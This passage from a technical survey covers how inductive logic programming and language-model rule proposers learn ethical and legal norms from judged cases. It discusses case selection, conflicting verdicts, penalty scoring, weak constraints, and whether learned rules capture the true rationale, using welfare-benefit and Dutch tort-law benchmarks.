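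Athakravi had tried the approach a year earlier on the revision under which VIPs commit a misuse merely by being VIPs. The system found nine facts that would refute this revision, such as that Charlie commits no misuse at step 2. A designer can confirm such a fact without foreseeing how the edited rules interact. Finding the facts was harder, because the solver at first produced over 30,000 answer sets. Restricting the outcomes it could assume reduced these to 1,152. Athakravi also suggested that, when the learner returns only a few revisions, asking any relevant question may be more practical than searching for the best one.

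### What GenEth asks for next

GenEth requests new situations, but it describes only the kind of case it needs, and the ethicist has to think of one. Anderson and Anderson list three kinds: cases in which the opposite action is preferable, cases that contradict earlier ones, and cases with duties or combinations of duties that the principle does not yet contain.

The dialogue about medication reminders shows the effect. After one case, in which the system should notify the overseer, the principle was `Δharm >= -1`. This also favours notifying whenever the two actions do equally well on harm. GenEth asked for a case in which not notifying is preferable, and the ethicist described the patient who would be only slightly more comfortable. The principle became:

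```
p(notify, do not notify) if
     Δharm >= 1
  or Δharm >= -1 and Δautonomy >= -1
```

The duty to maximise benefit had come up in that case but was missing from the principle. GenEth therefore prompted for a case in which the preferable action better satisfies this duty, which led to the case of the patient with debilitating symptoms.

These requests prevent a principle that always recommends the same action, but GenEth generates them by looking for combinations missing from the principle, so it can overlook conflicts missing from the cases. The last disjunct of the driving principle contains lower bounds for both lane-keeping and harm. If GenEth counts that combination as already covered, nothing would prompt it to request a case in which the two duties conflict.

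### Examples built around a known answer

The effect of the choice of examples is easier to see when the correct rules are known. In *Exploring ILASP Through Logic Puzzles Modelling*, Dreossi gave ILASP different sets of examples for four puzzles. Three positive and three negative examples were enough for ILASP to learn the rules for placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each pair targeted one constraint, much like a near miss.

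General examples worked much less well. For a sliding-tile puzzle, Dreossi supplied complete solutions that did not target any particular constraint, and ILASP learned no new rules from them. A solution shows only permitted moves, so a program that forbids nothing can fit it just as well. The same problem arises with records of lawful conduct. Dreossi concedes that all the successful examples "were constructed knowing what we wanted to learn", and that the rules ILASP could choose from always included correct ones.

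The examples must also be able to record that something did not happen. In the puzzle Star Battle, every row, column and region of a board must contain a set number of stars. ILASP learned which stars may not stand together, but in one version it did not learn that there must be enough of them, because the negative examples listed only what was on the board. A board with too few stars can't be a negative example in this format, since every correct board also contains those stars. The same problem arises with obligations, which people breach by failing to act.

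### Language models that propose rules

Researchers have recently begun using language models to propose rules, which logic programs then check. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the background knowledge, the examples and the mode declarations, and prompts it for three candidate rule sets. A Prolog program tests each candidate on all the examples. If none fits, the model receives a diagnosis, such as "too general", with some misclassified examples, and tries again, up to 20 times. ALBI keeps any rule that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, then works on the remaining examples.

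ALBI was on the provisional programme of IJCLR 2026, a conference on learning and reasoning. Benterki and colleagues tested it on 30 standard ILP tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With each model, ALBI solved every task, meaning that its rules fit the given examples, in an average of 1.4 to 1.7 rounds. Popper, which generates candidates with a solver, also solved all 30. It needed 6.8 rounds but only 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 to 1,632 seconds for ALBI.

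None of the 30 tasks concerns norms, where a language model's training would influence the rules it proposes. Given the predicates `discloses` and `consented`, a model can propose a plausible privacy rule from the names alone. If there are few verdicts, that rule will probably fit them, and the designer may mistake a view from the model's training for the officer's. As a control, Benterki and colleagues replaced all predicate names with meaningless ones, and the models still solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds. A designer could run the learner on a norm with the original names and again with meaningless ones, then compare the rules. If the rules differ, the names have influenced the choice, and a case on which they give different verdicts is a good one to put to the officer.

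Testing candidate rules can't make up for missing cases. One program-analysis task had no negative examples. Gemini still produced the textbook rules, but GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a rule while trying to shorten a correct solution, and the result still passed the test. The models also used inequality, which the mode declarations did not include. If they did this when learning a norm, the designer would no longer control what the rule may depend on.

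In *ADVENT* (2026), the language model instead invents new predicates. Prolog tests whether these predicates generalise across subsets of the examples, and an ILP system learns with them. The language model repeatedly invented predicates that were too specific to apply elsewhere. Borroto and colleagues combine language models with ILASP to answer questions, and *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) combines ILP with models that also process images.

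Published tests in which a language model proposes norms and a logic program checks them against judged cases are hard to find. The nearest attempt in law had a discouraging result. Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode how closely a stolen object adheres to the victim's body. The program ChatGPT wrote defined tight adherence as the thief's control over the object, and control as physical adherence. ALBI's user chooses the training cases. When several candidate rule sets fit those cases, ALBI keeps the one with the fewest rules, although a case on which the candidates give different answers would be more informative.

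### Whoever picks the cases can pick the norm

If the designer in the example of the eight rules about client data never asks about disclosures to colleagues, the other two answers leave two rules that differ only on those disclosures. The learner's bias toward shorter or longer rules would then determine whether the firm forbids them, even though nobody judged such a case. The omission could be accidental, because people who design a code to stop leaks naturally think of outsiders.

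The wording of a case can also suggest the verdict. A driver in GenEth speeds "for no apparent reason", and a patient in MedEthEx "has convinced himself" that he has no cancer. An ethicist might judge differently if the driver had a reason that the car couldn't detect, or if the patient doubted the diagnosis. Such wording matters more when there are few cases, because each verdict then eliminates a large share of the rules.

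Training cases can also be unrealistically simple. In the medication cases, the system has two options and is given how much the patient will benefit or suffer. In practice, the harm would often be uncertain, and the system could remind the patient again in ten minutes. Cases with only two options provide no evidence about when waiting is better than either. Anderson and Anderson recognise part of this problem and plan to include more actions and consider whether the system could postpone one of them.

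Held-out cases from the same designer would share these faults, so other people need to write the held-out cases. For the norm on client data, employees who have seen neither the predicates nor the learned rule could describe disclosures from their own work. Independent judges would give verdicts on the full descriptions, and someone else would translate the descriptions into predicates. If the rule does well on the designer's own held-out cases but badly on the employees', the designer's selection or wording is a likely cause. Situations that the predicates can't describe should also count as failures, because the test is meant to find such omissions. The organisers could check for leading descriptions by having two employees describe the same incident separately and seeing whether the verdicts agree.

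Such a test can be small because the rule is fixed before anyone writes the cases, so the earlier bound applies with a single hypothesis. If the rule makes no errors on thirty random cases, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 10% of cases of that kind. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test was only partly a test of this kind, since four outside ethicists gave their own verdicts but the situations still came from the project.

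## Noisy and conflicting moral judgments

When several people judge the same cases, some of their verdicts will conflict. The basic learning task doesn't allow for this, because it requires a complete and consistent hypothesis, which must reproduce every verdict. Designers can let the learner leave some verdicts unexplained, but whether they should depends on why the verdicts conflict.

### Four reasons for a conflict

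Suppose several compliance officers have judged ten disclosures of client data, all without the client's consent. They called nine of them violations and one acceptable. The odd verdict could have any of these causes:

| Reason | What happened | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | An officer ticked the wrong box | Leave the verdict unexplained until someone corrects it |
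| Missing feature | A court had ordered the disclosure, but no predicate records court orders | Report the conflict, so that the designer can add the predicate |
| Real exception | The data went to an ambulance crew, and the vocabulary has a predicate for emergencies | Learn the exception |
| Lasting disagreement | The officers know all the facts and still disagree about emergencies | Keep both views on record and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it |

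Confusing these causes leads to bad rules. If the learner treats the real exception as a mistake, the firm will forbid staff to tell an ambulance crew about a client's allergies. Treating a mistake as an exception will make the firm permit something nobody meant to permit.

The verdicts and descriptions are often consistent with several causes. If the odd disclosure has the same description as one of the other nine, no exception in the learner's vocabulary can separate them, but the other three causes remain possible. If its description is unique, all four remain possible, because a mislabelled case usually differs from the others in some way too. Suppose the vocabulary has 20 predicates, each true of half of all disclosures, independently of the others. The odd disclosure then satisfies 190 pairs of conditions. Each of the other nine fails a given pair with probability 3/4, so all nine fail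 it with probability (3/4)⁹, or 7.5%. On average, about 14 pairs would therefore single out the odd disclosure by chance, and the learner could return any of them as an exception.

Collecting more verdicts on the same disclosures can help distinguish the causes of conflict. Suppose a fifth of all verdicts are lenient. If these are random slips, an officer who judges the same disclosure twice will contradict herself 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If a fifth of the officers hold a more lenient view, each officer will repeat her own verdict, but officers will disagree with each other. If a feature is missing, officers who read the full file will agree about each disclosure, but disclosures with identical predicates will receive different verdicts. This check requires a record of who gave each verdict, which the examples in the tasks described so far do not include.

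Vague legal distinctions, such as the one between snatch theft and robbery in Italian law, make it harder to tell whether inconsistent judgments are mistakes. Dreossi (2025), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP*, points out that legal vagueness can remain even when all the information is available. A judge who classifies the same borderline theft differently on two occasions hasn't necessarily made a mistake either time.

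In GenEth, the ethicist works out why judgments conflict and can change a verdict or add a feature. The system has no equivalent option for ethicists who continue to disagree, as some did with its principles in the Ethical Turing Test.

### The price of an unexplained verdict

ILASP and FastLAS allow the designer to attach a penalty to each example. According to D'Asaro, FastLAS looks for the hypothesis H with the lowest total score:

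```
score(H) = cost of the rules in H
         + penalties of the examples that H leaves unexplained
```

ILASP scores a rule by its length (lower is better), whereas FastLAS lets the user define the score. Every solution must explain a hard example, which is one without a penalty, so if two hard examples contradict each other, there is no solution. Penalties can also express the levels of confidence that Corapi and colleagues wanted to give their use cases.

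In one of D'Asaro's examples, one judgment requires `p` to hold and another requires it not to hold in the same situation. With penalties of 3 and 1 respectively, FastLAS returns the rule `p.` and a score of 2, one point for the rule and one for the unexplained example. When D'Asaro swaps the penalties, FastLAS returns no rule and a score of 1.

If both penalties were 1, the empty hypothesis would still score best, because adding the rule would worsen the score by a point and explain no more examples. The objective thus favours whatever holds by default. When judges are evenly divided, the system learns no prohibition if the task is to learn prohibitions, and no permission if the task is to learn permissions.

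The same calculation determines when an exception is worth learning. Suppose the officers have called ordinary disclosures without consent violations, but have accepted k disclosures in emergencies, and each judgment carries a penalty of p. The templates require every exception to go under the name `excused`. Two hypotheses compete:

```
% cost 2
violation(A) :- discloses(A).

% cost 3 + 2 = 5
violation(A) :- discloses(A), not excused(A).
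excused(A)   :- emergency(A).
```

The short rule leaves k judgments unexplained, so its score is 2 + kp. The version with the exception explains every judgment and scores 5. The learner therefore adds the exception only if kp is greater than 3. With p = 1, three dissenting judgments produce a tie, and four are enough for the learner to add the exception.

A second exception adds less to the score than the first, because the condition `not excused(A)` is already there and only a rule that adds 2 is needed. Two exceptions can therefore be justified together even when one alone would not be. With three judgments about emergencies and three about court orders, each carrying a penalty of 1, including both exceptions gives a score of 7, against 8 for the short rule. With only the three judgments about emergencies, adding that exception would tie with the short rule.

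This threshold depends on the number of dissenting judgments, not on their share of the total. Three out of ten are too few, but four out of a thousand are enough. An unusual kind of case can therefore get its exception once enough people have judged cases of that kind.

The calculation changes if the officers disagree about the emergencies themselves. Let a be the number of judgments that accept such disclosures and v the number that call them violations. The short rule now leaves a judgments unexplained and the exception leaves v, so the learner adds the exception only if

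```
5 + vp < 2 + ap,   that is,   (a - v)p > 3
```

A minority can't meet this condition, however many people take part. If 45 of 100 officers accept disclosures in an emergency, the learned rule forbids such disclosures and doesn't show that opinion was divided. With p = 1, even a majority of 51 to 49 is too small to establish the exception. More data help a minority whose cases are unusual, but not one that disagrees with the majority about the same cases.

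A designer could raise the penalties for contradicting a group's verdicts or make some of those verdicts hard constraints. This might be reasonable if, for example, the group consists of the clients whose data are at stake. But the designer would then have to decide whose judgment counts for more, because the learner can't make that decision.

There is a principled way to set the penalties if all conflicts are mistakes. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. A hypothesis that leaves u of n verdicts unexplained then gives the data a probability of qᵘ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵘ. If each point of rule cost also halves the prior probability of a hypothesis, the hypothesis with the lowest score is the most probable one when

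```
p = log2((1 - q) / q)
```

For q = 0.1, p is about 3.2, so a single dissenting verdict justifies the exception for emergencies. For q = 0.3, p is about 1.2, and three are needed. Dreossi defines penalties as whole numbers, so a designer would have to rescale or round these values. The formula does not apply to lasting disagreement, because an officer who has thought about emergencies and reached a different conclusion has not made a random error.

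### Majority verdicts in a chatbot for teenagers

Someone has to set the penalties before learning starts. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, argue that this does not suit a system that learns continuously, because nobody knows in advance which examples will conflict. Their application is a chatbot for teenagers' mental health that learns from the responses people suggest.

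ICILP/R* builds on ILED, which can add conditions to a rule but cannot drop an example, so ILED fails when two examples have the same description but different verdicts. ICILP/R* detects a conflict when two of the very specific rules built from the examples have the same body but different heads. It scores each of these specific rules by taking the number of examples that support it minus the number that contradict it.

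ICILP/R* uses the scores at three points. When a new example contradicts an existing rule, it removes whichever has the lower score. When examples in the same batch conflict, it removes the specific rules whose scores are negative. After learning a new rule, it checks the rule against the stored examples and deletes it if its score has fallen to 0.

In the demonstration, the chatbot receives the same message three times, from a teenager who is sad and wants to die. Two people suggest restraining the teenager. A third suggests encouragement, which Wang and colleagues include as an example of malicious advice. A fourth message expresses only sadness and has no suggestion attached. ICILP/R* learned this rule:

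```
decision(restraint,X) :- want_to_die(X), input(X).
```

Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule is ethical because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. But the learning procedure does not use this law. It kept the rule because two of the three suggestions supported it, and it would have kept the dangerous rule if two of the three people had been malicious. A hard constraint against encouraging self-harm would have excluded the dangerous rule regardless of the count.

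The scores also make the system slow to change. Wang and colleagues criticise handwritten rules because they need frequent maintenance as ethical standards change. Yet if fifty past suggestions support a learned rule, more than fifty new ones have to contradict it before ICILP/R* drops it.

For the larger experiments, which have no moral content, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, a collection of labelled surveillance videos, and randomly changed a few labels. They compared ICILP/R* with two simpler ways of making ILED tolerate conflicts: discarding the current batch of ten examples, and stopping learning once conflicts reach a threshold. The table gives the average F1 score on held-out examples over five runs, with each class of activity weighted equally.

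| Average number of labels changed | ILED, discarding batches | ILED, ending at a threshold | ICILP/R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.933 |
| 5.2 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.732 |
| 10.4 | 0.490 | 0.527 | 0.664 |

(The published average for the threshold method in the last row is 0.439, but the five runs listed above it average 0.527.)

ICILP/R* did best at every level, although about ten wrong labels in 1,000 lowered its score to 0.664. Each test set contained only 100 examples, and most individual scores were close to 1, two thirds or one half. This pattern suggests that a few examples of rare activities largely determined the results.

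On the full CAVIAR data, ICILP/R* scored 0.850, compared with 0.907 for FastLAS, 0.837 for ILASP3 and 0.792 for the online learner OLED. This comparison is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers and dropped their own results on test sets with examples that they considered impossible and that their rules could not cover. On a task of grouping words into phrases, ICILP/R* averaged 0.748, compared with 0.733 for INSPIRE, another noise-tolerant ILP system.

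Changing labels at random imitates mistakes, so none of these tests covers disagreement between people. Wang and colleagues recognise that ethical standards differ between regions and propose a separate rule base for each. This would remove conflicts between regions, but people within a region also disagree, and majority scoring would still settle those disagreements.

### Ranking outcomes instead of forbidding them

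A rule that classifies acts as violations or not has to choose a side in every conflict. Weak constraints offer a more graded way to represent a norm. They attach costs to outcomes and leave the solver to rank them:

```
:~ chosen(A), discloses(A), not consented(A).  [3@1, A]
:~ chosen(A), delays_treatment(A).             [5@1, A]
```

The symbol `:~` marks a weak constraint. The first number in the brackets is the penalty for an outcome that matches the constraint, and the number after `@` is the constraint's priority level. Suppose a client is unconscious and a doctor asks about her allergies. Disclosing them carries a penalty of 3 and waiting for her consent carries a penalty of 5, so the solver selects disclosure. A hard constraint against disclosure without consent would have ruled out that option. Weak constraints also handle past breaches better, because a breach adds a penalty without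 eliminating every answer set.

The solver adds up the penalties at each level and compares outcomes at the highest level where they differ. If the designer moved the constraint on disclosure to level 2, the solver would prefer waiting, however heavily the delay was penalized. So levels can express priorities that a single weighted sum cannot. No set of fixed weights on MedEthEx's scale could fit its four training cases, but a designer could put respect for a fully autonomous refusal at level 2 and weigh harm and benefit at level 1.

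ILASP can learn weak constraints from comparisons, each with its own penalty. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, illustrate this with three items whose values are 1, 2 and 3. Two comparisons, each with a penalty of 2, place the item of value 3 below the other two. A third comparison, with a penalty of 1, places the item of value 2 above the item of value 1. A constraint that charges each item its own value explains the first two comparisons and leaves only the third unexplained, for a penalty of 1. (Fossemò and colleagues describe the learned constraint as favouring higher values, but that would contradict both of the comparisons with the larger penalty.)

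In their main study, Fossemò and colleagues collected the preferences of 54 people over 100 popular Italian recipes, with 210 labelled pairs of recipes per person, and trained neural networks on them. ILASP then learned weak constraints from the networks' predictions, giving a readable approximation of each network. FastLAS could not have done this, because it does not yet learn weak constraints from comparisons. Fossemò and colleagues label a pair as uncertain when the person's preference is unknown, and a learned theory represents such a pair by giving both recipes the same penalty. A designer could use the same label when a judge finds neither of two actions better.

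The study avoids conflicts between people by learning about each person separately. That works for recipes, since two people can eat different dinners, but a firm needs one policy on client data. Pooling the comparisons doesn't always produce a policy that the majority supports. Suppose three officers rank the options of disclosing (D), asking a manager (M) and refusing (R):

```
officer 1:  D, M, R
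officer 2:  M, R, D
officer 3:  R, D, M
```

Two of the three officers prefer D to M, two prefer M to R, and two prefer R to D. Weak constraints always produce a consistent ranking, so they must contradict at least one of these majorities. Each officer's own ranking leaves four of the nine comparisons unexplained, and no ranking does better. If all penalties are equal, the choice among these rankings therefore depends on which takes the fewest or shortest constraints to express, which is unrelated to the officers' views.

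### COMETH and the judgments of 101 people

Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) does this with COMETH, a model of how context affects moral judgments. COMETH is a useful comparison for ILP because people can read the features behind its predictions, though it doesn't learn logical rules.

Morlat and colleagues prepared 300 short scenarios about six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They recruited 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, and asked each to respond to 50 scenarios with blame, support or a neutral verdict. Each scenario therefore received about 17 judgments. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. Of the participants who judged it, 59% supported the farmer,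 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which corresponds to 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17.

For each action, COMETH groups scenarios whose judgments are divided in similar proportions. A language model then proposes short descriptions of the features each group's scenarios share, and marks which of these features each scenario has. COMETH learns a weight for every feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common judgment.

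Readers can check the features because they are visible. The features for the farmer's scenario include "Armed attacker", although the stranger is not described as armed or attacking anyone. This error could easily change a moral judgment.

COMETH's predictions matched the most common human judgment in about 60% of scenarios, averaged over three language models, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked the same models for a judgment directly. Much of this gap comes from the two smaller models, which often failed to answer in the required format. The 30% average is consistent with counting those failures as wrong answers. The largest model, Qwen 80B, always answered in the right format. It reached 44% to 46% on its own and 57% to 63% as part of COMETH, although it did better on its own for both kinds of lie and for illegal protest. COMETH also had the advantage of learning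 from the participants' judgments, whereas the models on their own received no examples.

Scoring predictions against the most common judgment ignores the disagreement that COMETH had recorded. In the farmer's case, a prediction of "support" counts as correct, although seven of the 17 people did not choose it. Morlat and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest the system could report its uncertainty or abstain.

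If an ILP learner receives each person's judgment as a separate example, any rule it learns will leave at least seven of the 17 unexplained. A designer should subtract this unavoidable penalty before concluding that a rule fits badly. The designer could also add a third verdict, `disputed(A)`, for scenarios on which fewer than, say, 80% of the judges agree. The learned rules would then describe which kinds of cases divide people, and the system could refer those cases to a person.

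## Whether the learned rule is the real reason for the decisions

Judges can agree on every case, and a learner can find a rule that reproduces every verdict, without the rule giving the judges' reason. Suppose a compliance officer treats a disclosure of client data as a violation whenever the client has not consented. Clients consent by signing a form, and the front desk scans each form. In all 500 cases on file, the client consented exactly when there is a scan, so both of these rules fit:

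```
violation(A) :- discloses(A), not consented(A).
violation(A) :- discloses(A), not scanned_form(A).
```

The rule about consent states the officer's rationale, the conditions that actually decide the cases, while the rule about scans only predicts her verdicts. Holding back some of the 500 cases as a test would not reveal the difference, because consent and scans coincide in those cases too. The difference appears when the scanner breaks down or a client consents by phone, and the rule about scans gives a guilty verdict for an employee who did nothing wrong. Even when the rule about scans gives the right verdict, it is a poor justification, because a missing scan does not wrong anybody.

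To measure how often learners make this mistake, researchers need cases whose rationale they already know. The rationale is rarely known for real cases, so most of the evidence comes from artificial ones.

### Six conditions for a welfare benefit

In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

1. Age: at least 60 for a woman or 65 for a man.
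2. Contributions: paid in at least four of the last five years.
3. Marriage: the claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. Residence: the claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. Capital: no more than £3,000.
6. Distance: the claimant lives near the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and far from it if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features describe these conditions, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features. He generated 2,400 claimants, half of them eligible. He divided the ineligible half into six equal groups and made each group fail a different condition. The remaining features were random, so most ineligible claimants failed several conditions.

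*Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) reports Bench-Capon's results with neural networks. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the claimants correctly. But when Bench-Capon tested them on claimants who met every condition except possibly one, he found that they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

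In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) rebuilt the data and repeated the experiment with modern networks. They explain that ineligible claimants in the 1993 data failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, so a rule with only four of the conditions could classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

We can calculate from the ranges in the rebuilt data how little the other two conditions, age and distance, matter. A random claimant has paid enough contributions with probability 6/32, is the patient's spouse with probability 1/2, is in the UK with probability 1/2 and has little enough capital with probability 0.3. All four conditions hold with a probability of about 0.014. A rule that ignores age and distance is wrong only about claimants who meet these four conditions but fail on age or distance, so it is right in 99.77% of cases. In a set of 2,400, age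 is the only reason for refusal in one or two cases.

In an extended abstract, Steging and colleagues report that their networks scored 99.79% on an ordinary test, almost exactly what this incomplete rule would score. They then tested the networks on claimants who all met the other five conditions, so that only age and sex mattered. The networks scored 63.24%, close to the 62.5% that a rule accepting everyone aged 25 or over would score.

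Steging and colleagues next trained networks on claimants who each failed exactly one condition or none. The score on the age test rose to 97.66%, while the score on the ordinary test fell only to 99.29%. They conclude that networks can learn the age condition from such data. The age test score supports this for the approximate age limit, but not for the difference between men and women. The test uses ages from 5 to 100 in steps of five, so the correct answer differs between the sexes only at age 60. A network that applied a limit of 60 to everyone would get 39 of the 40 combinations of age and sex right, a score of 97.5%. A graph of the networks' output for each sex, which Steging and colleagues describe as similar to the ideal, is better evidence that the networks learned the difference.

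Even when trained on more data of the original kind, 50,000 cases, the networks still missed the conditions on age and distance. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features, the networks learned both. The networks were therefore able to learn these two conditions, but with the full data they could predict well without them.

### Tests on Dutch tort law

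The welfare benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also used part of Dutch tort law, which determines when someone has to repair damage they caused. In a shorter paper with the same main title, they represent it with ten yes-or-no features. Written as a logic program, the law looks like this:

```
duty(X) :- damage(X), caused(X), unlawful(X),
           imputable(X), not wrong_purpose(X).
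unlawful(X) :- breaches_unwritten_law(X).
unlawful(X) :- breaches_right(X), not justified(X).
unlawful(X) :- breaches_statute(X), not justified(X).
wrong_purpose(X) :- breaches_statute(X), not meant_to_prevent(X).
```

Three more rules are needed because an act can be imputed to a person on the basis of fault, a statute or common opinion. The last rule covers statutory duties meant to prevent some other kind of damage.

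Ten features allow 1,024 cases, of which 112 involve a duty to repair. Steging and colleagues built one test set of 168 cases in which only unlawfulness decides the outcome, and another of 128 cases in which only imputability does. The table shows results for networks trained on 500 cases, averaged over 50 runs. The last row shows the score of a rule that leaves out the tested condition.

| | Ordinary test | Unlawfulness test | Imputability test |
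|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.45% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| Two hidden layers | 99.03% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.23% | 92.96% | 91.45% |
| Rule without the condition | | 66.67% | 87.50% |

A score of 91% on imputability looks respectable until one compares it with 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that the networks made mistakes only where the tested condition was false. On that basis, the network with three hidden layers imposed a duty in about 68% of the cases where the act was not imputable, and in about 21% of those where it was lawful. (The paper's own averages for these errors are 87.5% and 1.8%, which do not fit its accuracy figures, but either version shows that the networks largely ignored imputability.)

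The training data again help to explain the difference. Of the 912 cases without a duty, 56 lack one only because the act was lawful and 16 only because it was not imputable. Half of the 500 training cases had no duty, so the training set would include about 15 of the first kind and four of the second. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which cover practically all the possibilities, scored at least 99.5% on both tests. Steging and colleagues point out that anyone who has all the cases can simply look up the answer.

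All these results concern neural networks, although the test sets work for any kind of learner. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* (2023), Steging, Renooij and colleagues published both domains and the programs that generate the cases. They list ILP among the techniques that researchers could try on these domains.

### Do rule learners find the missing conditions?

Researchers had already applied rule learners to the welfare data. Johnston and Governatori built HeRO, which learns theories in defeasible logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. HeRO starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one with the greatest gain, which is the number of cases the new rule corrects minus the number it makes wrong. Adding conditions to a rule can never increase the number of cases it corrects, so HeRO can stop adding them once that number is no higher than the best gain so far.

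Johnston and Governatori first divided ages, distances and amounts of capital into ranges, using their knowledge of the domain. HeRO then learned this theory, with the weakest rule at the top and `-` for strong negation:

```
                          => grant
distance_short, inpatient => -grant
-spouse                   => -grant
absent                    => -grant
age_under_60              => -grant
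capital_over_3000         => -grant
```

The theory is 99.8% accurate, although it omits contributions, the higher age limit for men and half of the distance condition. Contributions are hard to learn because "fewer than four of five" requires ten rules, one for each pair of missing years. Among 2,400 of the rebuilt cases, only about three would fail on contributions alone, so all ten rules together would correct only about three errors.

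HeRO was 82% accurate on Bench-Capon's second dataset, in which each ineligible claimant fails a single condition, while his neural networks were 77% accurate. Johnston and Governatori attribute the missing contributions partly to HeRO's incomplete search and expect a more memory-efficient version to do better. In *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases*, they cite evidence that minimal theories tend to represent reality more faithfully. The welfare data are a counterexample, because the real rationale is longer than a theory that predicts almost perfectly.

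HeRO also found an equally accurate theory in which claimants are refused the benefit by default and receive it if they meet the listed conditions. The two theories differ when information is missing. A claimant with no record of whether they are married to the patient gets the benefit under the first theory but not under the second. The theories therefore place the burden of proof, an important part of a legal rationale, on different parties, and it is impossible to tell from complete records which theory is right.

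### Giving the learner reasons as well as verdicts

A learned rule can fit a decision without giving the real reason for it. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, addressed this problem by adding reasons to a few of the cases. In their introductory example, a bank gives credit to Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond, and an expert explains that she received it because she is rich. The rule "if blond, give credit" fits her case, but the learner can't use it to explain the decision because it leaves out the expert's reason. At least one rule that covers Mrs Brown must include every condition in that reason.

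Their learner, ABCN2, extends CN2, which learns if-then rules about the features of a single case. Bench-Capon, a co-author, knew the conditions for the benefit, but the colleagues who ran the learner did not. They trained it on 70% of the 2,400 cases and tested it on the rest.

When it was given no reasons for the decisions, CN2 learned six rules and reached 99% accuracy. Five were correct or nearly correct, but the sixth refused the benefit to everyone over 89. The rules included only one pair of missing contributions and nothing about distance.

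Možina and colleagues then looked for the training case that the learner most often misclassified in repeated internal tests. An expert explained the decision in that case, the learner started again with this explanation, and the process continued until the internal tests produced no errors. This took six or seven explanations, since the paper gives a total of seven but describes six, and the 2023 resource paper also gives six. The final eleven rules misclassified one of the 720 test cases. The rule about people over 89 had disappeared, and there were two rules about distance, with a threshold of 735 instead of 750.

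This is a large improvement, and the expert had to explain only a handful of the 1,680 training cases. But the final rules still misstate the condition on contributions. They refuse claimants who missed contributions in years 2 and 3 or years 2 and 4, and otherwise only some of those who missed at least three years. A claimant who missed exactly two years therefore passes in eight of the ten possible combinations.

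The rules also apply the age limit for women to men. No learner could have corrected this from the training cases, because every man aged 60 to 64 in them also failed for another reason. Možina and colleagues recognise that such gaps would produce systematic errors against particular groups.

Under this procedure, the officer gives a reason only when a prediction fails. In the example of the scanned forms, the wrong rule predicts every verdict correctly, so nobody would ask the officer to explain one. Asking for reasons in a random sample of correctly predicted cases would address this problem, but it would take more of the officer's time.

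Reasons also helped when Možina and colleagues replaced some training verdicts with random ones. With 20% replaced, ABCN2 scored 92.0% and CN2 88.7%. However, the explained cases remained free of errors, which favoured ABCN2. Možina cautions in his dissertation that too few experiments with experts have been done for a valid statistical test.

| Learner | Accuracy on the original kind of data | Main faults |
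|---|---|---|
| Bench-Capon's neural networks | 98.75–99.25% | Age and distance not properly learned |
| HeRO | 99.8% | No contributions, no higher age limit for men, half of the distance condition |
| CN2 | 99% | One of ten pairs of contributions, no distance, no higher age limit for men, false upper age limit |
| ABCN2 | 99.8% | Incomplete contributions, no higher age limit for men |

The accuracy figures do not reflect these differences. They are also not strictly comparable because, as Možina and colleagues note, the earlier papers give few details of how accuracy was measured.

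### Recent learners, and what ILP might add

Later work has again mostly measured accuracy. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) tested decision trees and a method that decides new cases by arguing from old ones. Both reached about 99.5% accuracy on 2,000 welfare cases when using the best way of handling conflicting cases. A rule without age and distance would be equally accurate, so this result does not show whether either method learned the rationale behind the decisions. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave a thorough evaluation of the rationale to others.

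The closest test to ILP is in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025). They used ABALearn, which uses an ASP solver to learn rules with exceptions from positive and negative examples. Given correct features, ABALearn had a higher F1 score than a decision tree on tort law when it learned from 1,000 or more cases, and matched the tree on the welfare data when it learned from more than 500. Vasileiadis and colleagues did not test individual conditions. They report that ABALearn often produced many long rules that were hard to follow, even from correct features. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes earlier work on this kind of learning as mainly theoretical.

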